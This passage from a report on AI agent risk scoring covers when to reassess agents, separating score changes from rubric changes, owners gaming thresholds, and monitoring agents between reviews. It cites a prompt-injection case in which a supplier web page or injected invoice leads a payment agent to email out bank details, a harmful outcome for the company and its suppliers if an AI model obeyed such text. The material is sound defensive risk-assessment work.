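Other public frameworks leave the ranking to the company or were not written for agents. OWASP aligns AIVSS with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary scheme whose four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. AIVSS scores are one input to the measure function and inform decisions to keep, limit or stop using an agent. Liu and colleagues point out that the Federal Reserve's guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7 and SR 26-2, explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI. They later cite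 the same guidance as a reason to place customer-facing transaction agents in at least Tier 2, which may be a wise minimum, but guidance that excludes agents is weak support for it.

### When to score again

OWASP names three occasions for a new assessment:

- a material change to the system, such as a new model, tool, memory store or outside connection
- a significant change in the threats, such as a new attack technique, or in the rules
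- a scheduled review, for example every quarter or every year

It adds that assessors should consider changes in combination, because two additions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. A tool that reads supplier websites and a tool that sends email might each pass a review, but together they would let a stranger use a web page to instruct the agent to email out bank details. Liu and colleagues give similar triggers, including wider access to data.

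Scheduled reviews can't keep up with software that changes every day. An agent with daily releases goes through about 90 versions in a quarter, and a quarterly review examines only one of them. Repeating a full test for each version may not be possible either. The main AI-Q experiment took 2,310 runs. If each run took two minutes and they ran one at a time, the test would last 77 hours, and three more versions would be released before it finished.

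A company can run a short test on every release and save the full one for OWASP's triggers. The short test should compare each version with a fixed baseline as well as with the version before it. Suppose attacks succeed 2 percent of the time and each release adds 0.1 percentage points. In 300 runs, the tester would expect 6 successes for one version and 6.3 for the next, a difference too small to detect. After 90 releases, the rate would be 11 percent and the tester would expect 33 successes, an increase that only the comparison with the baseline would reveal.

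The company can also install updates less often. Monthly updates would leave 12 versions a year to assess, but the company would run software with known flaws for longer. A short delay can also protect against malicious updates. The backdoored versions of LiteLLM were available for only about three hours, so a company that waited a day before installing anything new would have avoided them.

Ghosh and colleagues propose using an evaluator agent to monitor the production system between reviews. It would watch for signs such as tool errors or failed authorisation, and alert a person when the system's actions cross a limit set before release. This could catch unannounced changes, including those a vendor makes to a hosted model. Monitoring works only for risks with visible symptoms, and someone has to revise the limits as the system's normal work changes.

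### Separating a change in risk from a change in method

A score can also change because the scoring method was revised. Suppose the company scored the injected invoice with AIVSS version 0.5, then required a person to approve every payment, and then scored the invoice again with version 0.8, giving no credit for mitigation either time.

| | Version 0.5 | Version 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Before approval | 6.1, Medium | 8.6, High |
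| After approval | 5.6, Medium | 8.3, High |

The company's records would show a rise from 6.1 to 8.3, as if the approval step had increased the risk, even though either column by itself shows a small improvement. The company should score the old system with the new rubric before comparing scores.

OWASP makes it optional to record the base score, the factor sum and the other intermediate values, but a final score can't be converted from one version of the scoring system to another without them. A finding with a base score of 7.0 and a factor sum of 5.5 scores 6.1 under version 0.5, and so does one with a base score of 3.5 and a factor sum of 9.0. Under version 0.8, the first scores 8.6 (High) and the second 9.2 (Critical). The ten factor ratings are also worth keeping, each with a sentence of justification, in case OWASP redefines a factor.

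Test results have the same problem, because testers keep inventing better attacks. Suppose a company tests the old version of its agent with last year's attacks and the new version with this year's. The measured success rate doubles from 10 to 20 percent. The other two combinations show what happened:

| | Last year's attacks | This year's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 10% | 30% |
| New version | 5% | 20% |

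The new version is safer against both sets of attacks, but the attacks have improved. The company should keep the new version and plan for an attack success rate of 20 percent rather than 5. To fill in the table, the company has to run the new attacks on the old version before the vendor withdraws it.

The test format used by Ghosh and colleagues makes such comparisons easier because it defines a scenario separately from the text of the attack, so a tester can replace the attacks and keep the scenario. The number of runs and the judge should also stay the same. If a better judge becomes available, the company can use it to rescore the saved outputs from earlier tests.

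A company needs a fixed set of attacks to compare versions of its system, and a fresh set to estimate current risk, because a good result against old attacks is weak evidence of safety.

### Scoring to the threshold

The people who know an agent best usually want to release it. If they also score its risks, they have a reason to look for the lowest score they can defend, and the rubrics leave plenty of room for that.

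Suppose the company requires the board's approval for any finding of 7.0 or more. The injected invoice scores 7.1 with credit for partial mitigation. The owner argues that the agent's guardrails are strict, which lowers non-determinism from 1 to 0.5, and that its logs are complete, which lowers opacity from 0.5 to 0. Each claim is arguable, but together they lower the score to 6.9, so the finding no longer needs the board's approval.

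The threshold in TrustX ARC is sharper, because a single High rating puts an agent in Tier 3, which means outside validation and perhaps a board decision. If an agent's only High rating is for handling regulated data, its owner has a strong incentive to call that data "confidential" instead. The owner of a payment agent could cite a precedent for a lower rating, since Liu and colleagues' sample transaction agent has a Low rating for action authority.

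Security staff may instead rate agents too high, because an assessor who rates an agent too low may be blamed for an incident, while hardly anyone investigates a rating that was too high. If most findings end up Critical as a result, the ranking is as useless as if owners had got them all lowered.

OWASP reduces the problem by having developers supply the technical details and a security assessor validate the inputs. It also tells assessors to give no credit for mitigations unless they can demonstrate that these work. The developers still control much of the information, so the company could have someone from another department rescore a random tenth of the findings without seeing the first score. If the owners' scores are lower on average, the company can use the average difference to judge roughly how far to distrust them.

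It can also look for scores that cluster just below the threshold. A large number of scores at or below 6.7 may have an innocent explanation, because 6.7 is the highest score a finding with strong mitigation can get. But if fifteen findings score 6.8 or 6.9 and only two score 7.0 or 7.1, someone should check how the owners arrived at those scores.

### Whether rankings reduce incidents

Ranking risks is worthwhile only if the companies that do it suffer less harm. OWASP writes that organisations which have used AIVSS successfully over several cycles typically build up collections of recurring weaknesses and fixes, which save time in later assessments. That is plausible, but OWASP doesn't name the organisations or give incident figures in that passage.

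A fair test of a ranking would need many agents. Suppose 2 percent of agents have an incident in any month, and a good ranking halves that rate by directing repairs to the right places. A company with one agent would expect an incident about every four years without the ranking and every eight years with it, so it could learn almost nothing from its own incidents. Two groups of 100 agents would have about 24 and 12 incidents in a year, and even that difference would be statistically significant only about half the time.

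The comparison could also mislead, because companies that rank their risks tend to improve their monitoring too, so they might record more incidents while suffering fewer. For payment agents, counting the diverted payments that suppliers report would be safer, because a supplier that hasn't been paid will complain however well the company monitors its agent.
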